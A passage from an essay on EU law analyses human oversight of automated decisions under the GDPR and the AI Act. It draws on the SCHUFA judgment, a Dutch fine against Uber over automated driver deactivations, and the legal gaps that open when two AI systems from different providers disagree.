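Later decisions have made it harder to rely on a human at the end of the process. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the EU's Court of Justice considered a credit score that an agency supplies to lenders. Laux and Ruschemeier read the judgment as setting one test, which is whether the final decision rests decisively on the earlier automated one. If it does, Article 22 of the GDPR can apply even though a bank employee has the power to decide otherwise. A deployer could therefore comply with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still make an automated decision under the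 GDPR.

Taken literally, this could penalise a careful reviewer who nearly always agrees with a very accurate system. The EU guidelines suggest that such a reviewer differs from one who rubber-stamps by considering other factors and being willing to decide differently if those factors supported a different decision. To prove this, an organisation would need some cases in which the reviewer had disagreed with the system, or a test with planted errors.

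The timing of the review matters too. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 824.99 million euros for automated decisions about drivers. The authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber temporarily deactivated accounts over suspected fraud, and when it temporarily or permanently deactivated them over low ratings, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by CNIL, the French regulator that cooperated on the case. The decisions dated from 2018 to 2022, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

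Uber disputes the findings and told Reuters that it would appeal, according to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. In the copy of the report on Euronext, Uber says that it never automated permanent deactivations, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021.

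Even if Uber is right about the permanent deactivations, the authority's reasoning on temporary ones matters for escalation. A driver who cannot work loses income immediately, so a review several days later does not undo the effect. A system that blocks an account and then sends the case to a person has already made a decision. HEM's practice of freezing an object while a person decides could cause the same problem if the object were someone's account.

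### Two systems with different providers

Articles 14 and 26 of the Act concern a single system and the people who oversee it, and neither mentions a dispute between two systems. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors that arise from their interaction with people or other systems (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The July amendment also mentions "Agentic AI" in a list of codes for the bodies that assess high-risk systems. But neither provision specifies who decides a dispute or what that person must see.

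How these rules apply to a dispute between AI systems is therefore a matter of inference. Suppose an employer uses hiring systems from two providers, and one recommends an applicant whom the other rejects. The employer is the deployer of both, so it must assign competent people with authority over each, though it could make one person responsible for both. The disagreement might count as one of the anomalies that Article 14 requires an overseer to be able to detect.

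However, each provider has to explain only its own system, not why it would disagree with the other. One system might compare applicants with current staff, and the other with the job description. The employer would have to work out this difference and include it in the context package. The employer must also follow both providers' instructions, which would be impossible if each provider said to prioritize its own system's score. The Tupolev crew faced a similar problem with its contradictory flight manual.

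Being able to stop each system would not necessarily help. In the network slice example, stopping the transport loop would have prolonged the shortage, even if the loop had stopped safely. If the two systems had different deployers, each overseer could override only their own, and both might intervene at once and make the conflict worse. The Act contains no general rule about which system takes priority, whereas ICAO's rules set the priority between TCAS and air traffic control.

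These duties would probably not apply to many of the disputes described earlier. Buying shoes is not a listed high-risk use. Under the European Union's July regulation, a system used solely to optimise performance or efficiency does not have a safety function. That probably excludes many telecom agents, although one whose failure would endanger people could still be high-risk.

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to decisions about people, however many systems contribute to them. If an arbitrator always sided with the same system, a court following SCHUFA could treat that system's output as the real decision. If a person sees only the disputes, software alone decides every case on which the systems agree. In the background section's example, two systems disagreed on 32 of 100 questions. If all 100 were loan applications, software alone would decide 68 of them, including the four that both systems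 got wrong. The lender would need one of Article 22's exceptions for all 68, however carefully its arbitrator examined the other 32.
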